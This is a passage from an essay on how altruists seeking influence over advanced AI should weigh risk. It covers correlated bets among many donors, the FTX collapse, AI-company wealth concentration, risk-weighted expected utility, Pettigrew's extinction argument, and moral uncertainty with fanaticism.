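So far, the altruist in the running example has alone determined how much influence a set of values will have. Usually many people share the same values, and each controls only a small part of that influence. Even if the group's returns are concave, for example because an easily satisfied majority will trade with it, most members shouldn't be risk-averse about their own contributions.

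### What one person adds to the total

Let S be the total share that a set of values would get without one particular person, and let x be the share that this person adds. Both are uncertain. If x is small, the extra value is close to x multiplied by V′(S), the slope of the returns curve at S. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

change in expected value ≈ E[V′(S)] × E[x] + Cov(V′(S), x).

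E[V′(S)] is the average value of a little extra share across the possible outcomes for everyone else, and E[x] is the share the person can expect to add. The covariance measures whether x tends to be large when extra share is worth most, which on a concave curve is when S is small. It is positive for a bet that succeeds when like-minded people are otherwise doing badly, negative for one that succeeds when they are doing well, and zero for one unrelated to how they do.

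The formula leaves out the spread of x, which matters only through a correction of about ½ × E[V″(S) × x²], where V″ is the rate at which the slope of V changes. Making a bet a hundred times smaller divides this correction by ten thousand but the expected gain by only a hundred. So someone choosing between small bets that are independent of everyone else's can compare them almost entirely by expected share.

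The Arrow–Lind theorem of 1970 is a similar result about public projects. If a project's benefits are uncertain but don't depend on the wider economy, a government that spreads them over a large population can value them almost as if they were certain. The condition about the wider economy is essential because spreading a risk doesn't remove the part that hits everyone at once. Baumstark and Gollier, in *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, argue that a fallacious reading of the theorem helped to expand the public sector in several Western countries.

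### Four hundred altruists

Suppose 400 altruists each face the choice in the running example, with the stakes divided by 400. Each can either secure 0.025% of the influence over advanced AI or take a 20% chance of getting 0.25%. Their shared returns curve is V(s) = √s.

If all of them gamble and the outcomes are independent, about 80 will win. Their total share then averages 20%, with a standard deviation of only two percentage points. If every gamble instead depends on the success of the same AI company, they all win or all lose.

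| What the 400 altruists do | Expected total share | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| All secure their shares | 10% | 0.316 |
| All take independent bets | 20% | 0.447 |
| All bet on one company | 20% | 0.200 |
| 116 bet on the company, the rest secure their shares | 13% | 0.333 |

Under the same curve, the 20% bet is a bad idea for a lone altruist, but 400 independent versions of it are an excellent idea. The last row shows the best the group can do if it can bet only on the company, so even a risk that many people share can be worth taking in moderation.

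Now suppose 200 altruists have secured their shares and another 200 have bet on the company. Together they will have 55% if it succeeds and 5% if it fails. A newcomer with the same values can add the following amounts, in millionths of the value of full influence:

| Newcomer's option | Average slope × expected share | Covariance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure 0.025% | 481 | 0 | 481 |
| 20% chance of 0.25%, independent of the company | 962 | 0 | 962 |
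| 20% chance of 0.25%, if the company succeeds | 962 | −625 | 337 |
| 20% chance of 0.25%, only if the company fails | 962 | +156 | 1,118 |

The bet on the company has twice the secured option's expected share but is worth 30% less. The bet that can win only if the company fails is worth the most.

Most real bets fall between full independence and a single shared outcome. For instance, altruists working on different projects might rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI will develop. Suppose the 400 gambles share an unknown chance of success that averages 20% and follows a beta distribution, a standard way to model an uncertain probability. If the correlation between any two gambles is 0.1, the standard deviation of the total rises from two percentage points to about 13, but the expected value is still about 0.42. Securing everything would do as well for the group only if the correlation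 reached roughly 0.5.

Some people are averse to risk in their own contribution, which is a different attitude. Each of the 400 might hate the 80% chance of achieving nothing and choose a guaranteed 0.025% instead. If the bets they turned down were independent, the group would then get 0.316 rather than 0.447. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, call this sort of outcome collective defeat. They argue that such preferences can't come from benevolence, because a benevolent person wants the world to be better, whoever improves it.

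They also show that these preferences violate *stochastic dominance*: people who hold them will sometimes reject an option that is at least as likely as the alternative to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Suppose a coin flip will give the altruists' values 10% on heads and nothing on tails, and someone could change this to nothing on heads and 11% on tails. The change is clearly an improvement. But the person making it would cause either a loss of 10 points or a gain of 11, and anyone sufficiently averse to that spread would refuse.

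### The argument about donors

Altruists have mostly discussed these questions in connection with money. In *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, Christiano (2013) argues that how risk-averse a small donor should be in the stock market depends mainly on how quickly returns diminish for the cause as a whole, and hardly at all on the donor's size. People tend to give in proportion to their income, so if markets do 10% better, every cause should expect about 10% more money, whether it has a million donors or just one. A small donor who invests in the stock market will therefore have more to give when others do too. This correlation undermines the natural argument that small donors should be risk-neutral because their savings are tiny compared with everyone else's donations.

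Tomasik (2013) illustrates this with a charity that prevents one unit of suffering per dollar up to $100 million and 0.9 units per dollar after that. If it has $110 million, an extra dollar prevents 0.9 units, however little the donor gives. If a market crash cuts its funds to $90 million, an extra dollar prevents a whole unit. Donations do fall with the market, as in 2008–09, when the market fell by 38% and donations to Yale fell by 28%. But Tomasik doubts that this correlation matters much, because a charity's returns diminish far more slowly than a person's enjoyment of money.

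He does expect returns to diminish for a single very large donor, and guesses that $1 billion would do at most 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million. If returns follow a curve of s raised to a power, his guess implies a power of at most about 0.83 to 0.90. Any power above about 0.7 favours the 20% bet.

Christiano also recommends risky investments, for two reasons. Shares have historically returned so much more than safe assets that even someone with logarithmic returns to money should hold a lot of shares. He also suspected that other altruists invested about as cautiously as everyone else, in which case a small donor should take extra risk to bring altruists' combined portfolio closer to the ideal.

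The second reason depends on what other altruists own. If they hold too much of one risky asset, a small donor who follows Christiano's principle should buy something else, ideally something that does well when that asset does badly. Tomasik gives similar advice about careers. If two altruists each plan to join a startup with a 3% chance of making them $10 million, and a second $10 million would do much less good than the first, they should join different startups. The chance that at least one succeeds is then almost 6% instead of 3%.

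### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give away nearly all of his wealth. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2022), a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, he said that more good is always more good, and that donors could probably spend at least $100 billion before running out of good uses for money. He therefore thought altruists should aim for very large successes, even if they were unlikely. When he was considering whether to start FTX, he gave it a 20% chance of being at all successful, and he was the most optimistic person at his company.

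That was a reasonable attitude when FTX was only an idea, because few altruistic projects depended on it. By the time of the interview, he was the biggest source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and all the staff of the Future Fund, which gave away its money, resigned (80,000 Hours, 2022). Cryptocurrencies crashed that year, and so did shares in Meta, a major source of wealth for Dustin Moskovitz, another of the movement's largest donors.

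Whether a bet is worth taking depends on its size relative to the cause's total funding. Suppose a bet has an even chance of multiplying the stake by 2.2 or losing it all, and the value of a cause's funding is the square root of the total. A donor who provides 1% of the funding should bet all of it, since this raises expected value by about 0.05%. If a donor who provides half of the funding bets all of it, expected value falls by 1.4%. The bet becomes harmful once the stake exceeds about a third of the cause's funding. A founder who keeps reinvesting in a successful company can pass that point without making a new decision.

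FTX is an imperfect test of lawful risk-taking because Bankman-Fried committed fraud with his customers' money. Coinage's *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years* quotes testimony that he called himself "truly risk neutral". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the judge thought Bankman-Fried had weighed the risk of getting caught against the probability of large gains. An honest bet that failed would have cost the movement its money, but this one also hurt customers and damaged the reputation of the causes he supported, so the outcome was much worse than zero.

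Bankman-Fried also defended a more radical kind of neutrality. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing in principle to keep playing, double or nothing. After ten rounds, the expected value is 22% higher than at the start, but there is only about a 0.1% chance that anything is left. Diminishing returns to money or influence can't justify refusing this game, because its prize is measured in value itself. Even if he was right about the game, he could have been wrong about how quickly $100 billion would run out of good uses.

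### When money and influence depend on the same company

The movement's wealth may now be even more concentrated. The AI developer Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Dozens and perhaps hundreds of its employees have probably pledged at least 10% of their income to effective charities, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Moskovitz, who founded the grantmaker Coefficient Giving with his wife, Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the couple have moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit.

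Canelakes (2026) describes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* how quickly such wealth can change. An estimate put the company's and its employees' charitable commitments at $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95. Four days later, with the shares at $87.64, the same commitments were worth about $144 billion. The estimate leaves out the cofounders' legally non-binding pledge to give away 80% of their own shares.

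Lewars (2026), in *Most donors get risk wrong*, warns that if AI valuations crash, most of the movement's funding will fall at once, just when a dollar is worth most. Lewars, who advises large donors and runs a fund for them, urges those with AI wealth to diversify. Christiano recommended the opposite in 2013, but both base their advice on the risks other altruists are taking. Christiano thought they were taking too little risk, while Lewars thinks they are taking too much of the same risk. Many shareholders can't diversify yet, because most can't sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and the cofounders face restrictions for up to a year.

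A failure at such a company could be especially bad for altruists who want to influence AI, because they could lose their money and, if some of them help decide how the company trains its models, much of their direct influence.

One argument for betting on AI companies anyway is that their shares might do best in worlds where AI advances fastest, and influence over AI could matter most in those worlds. Christiano argues more generally that altruists should want to be rich in the situations where their cause can best use the money. In the example with 400 altruists and a newcomer, the bet on the company would be as good as an independent one only if influence mattered about 3.3 times as much when the company succeeds as when it fails.

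### When one decision is most of the total

Treating a decision as marginal makes sense only if it changes the total slightly. A handful of people might choose the values of the most powerful AI systems, and their decisions could change the total a lot. Christiano made a similar exception for donors who provide much of the funding for an unusual cause.

Suppose one actor controls a fraction f of what the 400 altruists controlled between them, and bets all of it while everyone else secures their shares. With the square-root curve, expected value is

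0.2 × √(0.1 + 0.9f) + 0.8 × √(0.1 × (1 − f)).

This is higher than the 0.316 from securing everything as long as f is below 64%. So an actor doesn't have to be tiny to take a bet this generous, although anyone who controls more than about 29% would do better to bet only part of their share. With less favourable odds, the limit is lower, as it was for the donor who could multiply their money by 2.2. An actor who controls everything faces the same choice as in the running example.

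### When altruists reason alike

Even people who each control very little might in effect decide together. Suppose the 400 altruists can't communicate, and each reasons that if the others secure their shares, a bet on the company will add almost exactly twice as much value as another secured share. That is correct, but if they all bet on the company for this reason, the group's expected value falls to 0.20. They wrongly assume that the others will choose differently despite reasoning the same way.

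Altruists should instead ask which rule would be best if they all followed it. One answer is for each to bet on the company at random with a probability of 29%, which gives the group an expected value of about 0.333. If they can see what the others have done, they don't need to randomise. Each can join the bet if doing so adds more than a secured share would, which stops being true once about 116 have joined.

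If their bets are independent, identical reasoning does no harm, as with the altruists in different quantum branches, and all 400 should gamble.

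## Risk aversion as a principle of choice

Some philosophers think it can be rational to take the certain 10% even if returns to a share are linear. They reject the rule that a gamble is worth the average of its possible values.

### Ranking outcomes before weighing them

The best-developed alternative is the philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*. To value a gamble, start with its worst outcome. Then work upwards, adding each improvement over the outcome below it, multiplied by a weight. Under ordinary expected utility, the weight is the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak first passes this probability through a function r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and represents the person's attitude to risk. For three outcomes worth u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the value is

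u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

If r(p) = p², the 20% bet is worth 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, less than the certain 10%, which is worth 0.10 whatever r is. With this r, a gamble is worth what you would get on average if you played it twice and kept the worse result, because if one play has chance p of doing at least as well as some outcome, two independent plays both do so with chance p².

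Milder risk aversion also favours the certain share. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Choosing the 49 seems reasonable, and r(p) = p^1.04 is enough to justify it. At the other extreme, Buchak considers it close to unreasonable to care more than five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, according to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022).

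| r(p) | Value of the 20% bet | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| p (no risk aversion) | 0.20 | the bet |
| p^1.43 | 0.10 | equal |
| p^1.5 (Pettigrew's "moderately" risk-averse person) | 0.09 | the secured share |
| p² | 0.04 | the secured share |
| p^2.58 (about Buchak's limit) | 0.016 | the secured share |

### The price of leaving expected utility

Expected utility theory includes a principle called *independence*. If two options have the same result in some cases, those cases shouldn't affect which option you choose. Maurice Allais, an economist, showed in 1953 that many people's preferences violate it, and so do the preferences of someone with r(p) = p². Suppose an altruist with linear returns will draw one of a hundred tickets, each of which gives their values a certain share:

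| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Tickets 3–100 | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.100 |
| First choice, risky | 50% | 0 | 10% | 0.098 |
| Second choice, safe | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.00004 |
| Second choice, risky | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 |

The altruist takes the safe option in the first choice and the risky option in the second, although in both choices the two options differ only on tickets 1 and 2, and in the same way. No returns curve can lead an altruist who maximises expected value to choose like this.

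Buchak answers that a person can reasonably care about a gamble as a whole. In the first choice, the safe option guarantees the altruist something, while the risky option might leave them with nothing. In the second, they will probably get nothing whichever option they choose.

But this makes it hard to stick to a plan. Suppose the altruist faces the first choice and plans to play safe, then learns that the ticket is number 1 or 2. They now choose between a certain 10% and an even chance of 50%. The gamble is worth 0.5² × 0.50 = 0.125, so they abandon the plan. Beforehand, they would have given up almost 2% of their share to avoid hearing the news. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) notes that Buchak defends turning down free information in such cases because it might be misleading. Here, the news would lead the altruist to take a gamble with a 50% chance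 of leaving them with nothing.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give an example that this defence doesn't cover. Two planets will either both become utopias, worth 100 each, with a probability of 70%, or both become dystopias, worth −100 each, with a probability of 30%. With r(p) = p², this gamble is worth −2 on a single planet, so an empty planet, worth 0, would be better. Humanity can go extinct now and leave the other planet alone, which is worth −2. Or it can wait, with a 50% chance of developing the technology to prevent civilisation there too, and then go extinct. Waiting gives a 50% chance of replacing the other planet's gamble with a certain 0, yet its risk-weighted value is −15.5, because the added chance of 0 reduces the weight on the utopia more than the weight on the dystopia.

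Another objection, from Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, is that we should consider the whole series of choices a decision belongs to, and that all but the most risk-averse people would want us to maximise expected value throughout a long series. For example, with r(p) = p², each of the 400 altruists' small bets, valued alone, is worth less than half as much as the secured share it replaces. But if returns are linear and the bets are independent, all 400 together are worth about 0.19, compared with 0.10 for securing everything. This is a good argument against refusing small, independent bets one by one, but it is much weaker when a single event decides the whole outcome, because there may be no later bets to make up for a loss.

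### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Pettigrew asks what happens if longtermists, who give priority to improving the very long-run future, adopt a risk-averse rule. He assumes that value is total human happiness minus suffering, and measures it in years of extremely happy life. The table lists the four futures in his model, and the weight each receives if r(p) = p^1.5:

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight after applying r |
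|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10^11 | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donation can lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raise the probabilities of the other three futures in proportion. This adds about a billion happy years in expectation, but the donation's risk-weighted value is lower than that of doing nothing. A donation that makes a painless extinction *more* likely by the same amount has the highest risk-weighted value of the three options.

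Most of this comes from r reducing the weight on the long happy future, which falls by a factor of more than 300, while the weight on misery rises by only half. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but it ends up with about a fifth of the miserable one's weight.

Pettigrew finds that the verdict holds under large changes in the probability of extinction but is more sensitive to the probability of the long happy future. If that future is still a hundred times as likely as the miserable one but has a probability above about 1 in 10,000, preventing extinction is the better choice under the same r. With r(p) = p², the threshold is about 1 in 100. So an altruist who thinks the long happy future is reasonably likely can be quite risk-averse and still want humanity to survive.

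It could be hard to avoid the problem by making only the happy future more likely. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), a short early version of the argument, gives the example of AI safety research, which might produce blueprints for the misuse it was supposed to prevent.

### A secured share doesn't remove the worst futures

The same concern about terrible outcomes can turn a cautious altruist against the certain 10%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that whoever holds the rest of the influence creates a terrible future, worth −2 on the scale where full influence is worth 1. Only full influence rules this out. With r(p) = p² and linear returns, the options compare as follows:

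| | No risk of a terrible future | 10% risk unless the altruist has full influence |
|---|---|---|
| Secured 10% | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| 20% bet | 0.04 | −0.27 |

The altruist is equally risk-averse in both columns. The bet is better in the second column because it lowers the overall chance of the terrible future from 10% to 8%, while the secured share leaves it at 10%. Being cautious about one's share can therefore conflict with being cautious about how the world turns out.

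A small share could still be the cautious choice if its holder used it to make the terrible future less likely. In this example, reducing the risk from 10% to 9% would be enough to make the secured share better again. A risk-averse altruist may therefore care more about what they can prevent with the share than about how many galaxies it controls.

### Whose attitude to risk should count?

So far, the extinction argument applies only to people who are themselves risk-averse. Pettigrew also argues that morality requires everyone to use a risk-averse rule. In his example, eight hikers are roped together on a dangerous mountain. They agree on how much reaching the top and avoiding injury matter, but three are risk-averse enough to want to turn back, while the others want to go on. The leader can't consult them, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He concludes that when a choice could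 harm other people, we should combine their attitudes to risk, give extra weight to the cautious ones, and choose by the result. Most people seem to be risk-averse, so the combined attitude probably would be too. He doesn't say we should hasten extinction, and leaves open whether the argument instead counts against the longtermist's assumptions.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that the hiker example supports such a general rule. They suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the leader should avoid exposing people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has consented, even without knowing how risk-averse the patient is.

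They add that the rule can make every option wrong when our choices affect who will exist. For example, suppose a child you have now would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up risk-averse. If you wait, you would have a different child, who is certain to be merely satisfied but would grow up to love risk. You should have waited if we judge by the first child's attitude to risk, but you should have had a child sooner if we judge by the second's. Attempts to shape the far future would affect who exists on a vast scale.

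Mogensen objects that Pettigrew's rule doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk. Suppose two people each have a wellbeing of 5, and a coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. The total would rise from 10 to 11 however the coin landed, so Pettigrew's method favours the flip. But if both people have r(p) = p², the flip is worth only 2.75 to each of them, and both would refuse it. Pettigrew replies to a similar case that any plausible decision theory will sometimes override unanimous preferences if the aim is to maximise total wellbeing. Mogensen accepts this, but says that a rule that overrides people's preferences can't be justified as a way of respecting them.

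The alternative is to work out how good each option is for each person, using that person's own attitude to risk, and then add up the results. Total utilitarians can't accept this method because it rejects the coin flip, which is certain to produce more wellbeing. It also arguably can't be applied to people who might never exist, since they have no level of wellbeing in futures without them. These objections make the case for a universal duty of risk aversion look weak to me, but they don't show that a personally risk-averse altruist is making a mistake.

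Even that altruist has better options than hastening extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that, whatever one's attitude to risk, it would be better to replace a given chance of a miserable future with a chance of a middling or happy one than with a chance of extinction. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. War, engineered diseases or a reckless rush to advanced AI could easily make a miserable future more likely.

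### Wanting to be sure of having made a difference

Someone might also take the secured share because, like the 400 altruists who turned down good bets, they would hate to achieve nothing themselves. Greaves and colleagues call this *difference-making risk aversion*. In the running example, it is hard to tell apart from caution about how the world goes, because without the altruist their values would get nothing, so the difference they make is the whole outcome. The two are easier to distinguish when things might go well or badly without the altruist.

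Such preferences can violate stochastic dominance even when the option they reject is much better for the world. In a case adapted from one by Greaves and colleagues, a coin flip decides how good the world will be, and an altruist can do nothing or choose one of two projects:

| | World if heads | World if tails | Difference made if heads | Difference made if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – | – |
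| Project A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Project B | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Project A leads to a world worth 10 or 20, and Project B to one worth 10 or 30, with equal chances in each case. B stochastically dominates A, so anyone who cares only about how good the world is should prefer B. But A is certain to make a difference of 10, while B is equally likely to make a difference of 30 or none. An altruist who applies r(p) = p² to the difference they make values B at only 0.5² × 30 = 7.5, which is less than 10, so they choose A.

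When the 400 altruists all chose the safe option, the result was worse on average, but such choices can also lead to a result that is certain to be worse. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does harm as bad as losing half a life, or a risky one with an equal chance of saving four lives or none. The risky projects always have opposite results, so choosing both saves exactly four lives. With r(p) = p², each person values the risky project at 1 and the safe one at 1.5, so both choose the safe one. The combined result is as good as saving three lives, whereas the two risky projects would certainly have saved four.

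Greaves and colleagues suggest that a wish for a meaningful life may drive such choices, and they don't say this is always wrong. An altruist who wants a guaranteed share can check their motives by asking whether they would still want it if someone else got the credit.

### When uncertainty about everything else favours the bet

Someone who cares about the whole world also has to consider uncertainty about its value that doesn't depend on their own choice. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) argues that this background uncertainty can require even very risk-averse people to choose almost as if they were maximising expected value. The argument relies only on the principle that we should reject stochastically dominated options, which is also part of Buchak's theory.

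Tarsney imagines that Methuselah, the only conscious being in the universe, can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. In a second version, a magic box will later add a random number of happy or unhappy years, which is equally likely to fall inside or outside the range from −10,000 to 10,000. The certain option then gives Methuselah a 50% chance of at least 100 happy years in total, and the gamble gives him a 50.2% chance. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching any other total. This is because an extra 100 years matters only if the box leaves him less than 100 years short of that total, while an extra 1,500 matters across a range fifteen times as wide, which makes up for the lower probability of getting them.

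This works only if the background uncertainty is wide compared with the stakes, and the probability of very good and very bad totals doesn't fall too quickly as they get more extreme. The background uncertainty must also be independent of the gamble, so the result doesn't cover a bet on a company that many other altruists depend on.

For ordinary gambles, the background uncertainty doesn't have to be enormous. Suppose an option has a 50% chance of causing one death and some chance of saving two lives. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing if the chance of saving them is above 25%. If the altruist is 95% sure that the background value is within 500 lives of zero, Tarsney calculates that the option is stochastically dominant once that chance is above about 25.2%.

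The gap is much wider for long shots. If the possible gain is 2,000 lives, the gamble has the higher expected value at any chance above 0.025%, but it is dominant only above about 0.3%. For a choice between saving one life for certain and a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number, Tarsney estimates that the long shot stops being dominant at a probability of no more than about one in a billion, if the background uncertainty spans about a billion lives. Below that probability, a person may refuse the long shot however large its prize.

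A 20% chance is far above any such threshold, but the stakes in the running example are also far larger. Assuming background uncertainty has the same shape as in Tarsney's calculation, the 20% bet dominates the certain 10% only if the altruist's 95% range for the value of everything else extends at least 1.6 times the value of full influence on either side of its centre. A range of a billion lives is far too narrow if full influence could create 10^52 lives. For one of the 400 altruists, whose bet is 400 times smaller, a range of about 0.4% of the value of full influence on either side would be enough.

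A small chance that we are alone makes the argument much less secure for someone deciding for everybody. Suppose the background uncertainty has the same shape as before and is five times as wide as the bet requires, but there is a 5% chance that nothing outside the altruist's influence has any value. The world's total value then has a 52.5% chance of reaching at least 0.10 with the certain 10% and about a 49.8% chance with the bet, so the bet no longer dominates. A risk-averse altruist who takes that possibility seriously can choose the certain 10% without violating stochastic dominance.

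## Moral uncertainty and the fanaticism objection

Many altruists don't know whether value has a limit. Suppose one of them takes seriously both a linear view, on which a guaranteed 10% share of influence is worth 0.10 as much as full influence, and a bounded view, on which it is worth 0.90 as much. A 20% chance of full influence, and otherwise none, is worth 0.20 on either view, so the bet is better on the linear view and the guaranteed share is much better on the bounded view.

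### Combining two curves

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends a method called *maximising expected choiceworthiness* (MEC), where choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an option. For each theory, you multiply the option's choiceworthiness by your credence in the theory (how likely you think it is to be true). You then add up the results and choose the option with the highest total.

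Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to give money away. The winner has 40% credence in an impartial view, on which giving to an effective malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving to family is worth 10. The other 60% is in a view that favours relatives, on which the charity is worth 40 and family 60. The expected value is 424 for the charity and 40 for family, so under maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) the winner should give to the charity, although the view that favours relatives is more likely to be true. MEC takes account of the stakes as well as the probabilities, as people do when they wear a seatbelt on a journey that will probably be safe.

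To use MEC in the running example, we need to know how much is at stake on one view compared with the other. Let K be the difference between full influence and none on the linear view, divided by the same difference on the bounded view. If the bounded view is right, the secured share is better by 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. If the linear view is right, the bet is better by K × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.10K. An altruist with credence b in the bounded view should therefore take the secured share when

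0.70 × b > 0.10 × K × (1 − b),

which means that the odds on the bounded view, b / (1 − b), must be higher than K / 7. If K is 1, a credence of 12.5% is enough. If K is 1,000, the altruist has to be more than 99% confident that value is bounded.

### What could settle K

Calling full influence 1 is harmless when we use one curve at a time. Once we add two curves together, doing so on both of them amounts to assuming that K is 1. Other assumptions are at least as natural, and they lead to very different answers. For the first three rows of this table, the bounded view's curve is V(s) = 81s / (1 + 80s), which gives 0.90 for a 10% share:

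| What the two views agree about | K | Credence in the bounded view that justifies the secured share |
|---|---|---|
| The value of full influence | 1 | 12.5% |
| The size of the gap between the two options | 7 | 50% |
| The value of a very small share | 81 | 92% |
| The value of a tiny part of one star system, if one system provides half of the maximum value | about 10^22 | practically 100% |

Forethought gives a reason to reject the first row. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. If two views must always agree about the value of the best possible future, this discovery should have cut the linear view's weight more than a billionfold in any choice about a project of known size. It seems absurd that a moral view should lose nearly all its weight in such choices because the universe turned out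 to be larger.

The second row comes from *variance voting*, which rescales the theories so that their values for the available options have the same variance. When there are only two options, this makes the gap between them equal on both views, so the altruist follows whichever view they find more likely. Forethought warns that a method that depends on the available options can lead someone through a series of choices back to where they started. The alternative is to equalise the variance across a fixed range of possible futures, but then K depends on which futures the range includes and how likely each is. For example, K is 9 if half of them give the altruist's values nothing and half give them 10%, but one ninth if half give them 10% and half give them everything.

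MacAskill and colleagues think that moral theories share a single scale that doesn't depend on any of them. Each theory then has separate *amplified* versions, which rank every gamble the same way but put, say, a thousand times as much at stake. The value of K depends on which versions of the two views the altruist should believe, and they suggest deciding this by looking at what caused the uncertainty. Their example is Sophie, who used to think that her family's welfare mattered more than that of strangers and now suspects that everyone's matters equally. If she suspects this because the new view is simpler, strangers should probably matter as much on the new view as they did on the old one. If her reason is that whom she is related to seems arbitrary, strangers should matter as much on the new view as her family did on the old one.

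By the same reasoning, an altruist drawn to the linear view because the trillionth happy life seems to matter as much as the first should hold the value of the first life fixed, which makes K large. Someone drawn to the view for a different reason might reasonably arrive at a smaller K.

If the altruist is unsure about K, their choice can depend on which view's units they use to measure value, even if their beliefs about K stay the same. Suppose they think K is equally likely to be 1 or 81. In units of the bounded view, full influence on the linear view is worth 41 on average, and the secured share is better only if their credence in the bounded view is above 85%. In units of the linear view, full influence on the bounded view is worth either 1 or 1/81, about 0.51 on average, and a credence of 22% is enough. A universal scale would resolve this in principle, since there would be a fact about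 which view has the uncertain stakes, but it's hard to see how anyone could find it out.

### Three views and two plans

Forethought works through a similar problem with an altruist who divides their credence equally between three views. These are the values of four possible futures:

| View | Worst future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
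| Bounded above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bounded above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The altruist can choose a safety-focused plan, with a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. Or they can choose an upside-focused plan, with a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future.

One method is to use the numbers as they stand, which assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is the same size on all three views. The plans then have these expected values:

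| Plan | Unbounded view | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Upside-focused | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999.3 | −333 |

The safety-focused plan wins by a huge margin because of a single number, the −10,000. If the worst future on that view were only three times as bad as the best one is good, the upside-focused plan would be slightly better.

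Forethought also compares the views in pairs. On both the unbounded view and the view bounded only above, bad things add up without limit, so it is natural to assume that the worst future is equally bad on both. This assumption multiplies every value on the unbounded view by 10,000. The two bounded views have the same upper limit on value, so their numbers stay the same. The safety-focused plan is now worth about 167 on average and the upside-focused plan about 1,667, which reverses their ranking.

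Scaling by variance makes the plans look about equally good, with the safety-focused plan slightly ahead in Forethought's calculation. This result depends on the probabilities used to calculate the variance. If all four futures are given equal probability, the upside-focused plan scores higher, at 0.46 to 0.35.

Forethought doesn't want to draw strong conclusions from such a difficult subject, but it suggests that on the most plausible methods, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger if value is unbounded. In the running example, that would make K greater than 1, so a 12.5% credence in the bounded view alone wouldn't justify the secured share.

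### When a tiny credence decides

The −10,000 also shows how MEC can go wrong. Suppose the altruist gives almost no credence to the view bounded only above and splits the rest equally between the other two views. On the first method, the upside-focused plan should win, by 0.60 to 0.41. But a credence of about 1 in 5,000 in the view they reject is enough to reverse the ranking.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) can let a moral theory decide what someone should do even if they have almost no credence in it. This is fanaticism about theories, a problem that MacAskill and colleagues say the philosopher Jacob Ross was the first to raise. It differs from fanaticism about outcomes, where a tiny probability of an enormous payoff decides what to do. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism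 and 1% credence in an absolutist theory that never permits lying. If lying is infinitely wrong on the absolutist theory, MEC forbids the lie, and would still forbid it if Doug's credence in absolutism were one in a trillion.

Ross suggested that Doug could either accept the conclusion or deny that it is rational to give such an extreme theory any ordinary positive credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both responses. If Doug's credence were zero, no evidence could change his mind, but he should surely reconsider if all his intellectual peers came to believe in absolutism after long reflection. Accepting the conclusion also fails, because Doug should give some credence to a theory on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. Both options then have some chance of being infinitely wrong and some chance of being infinitely right, so their expected choiceworthiness is undefined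 and MEC cannot rank them.

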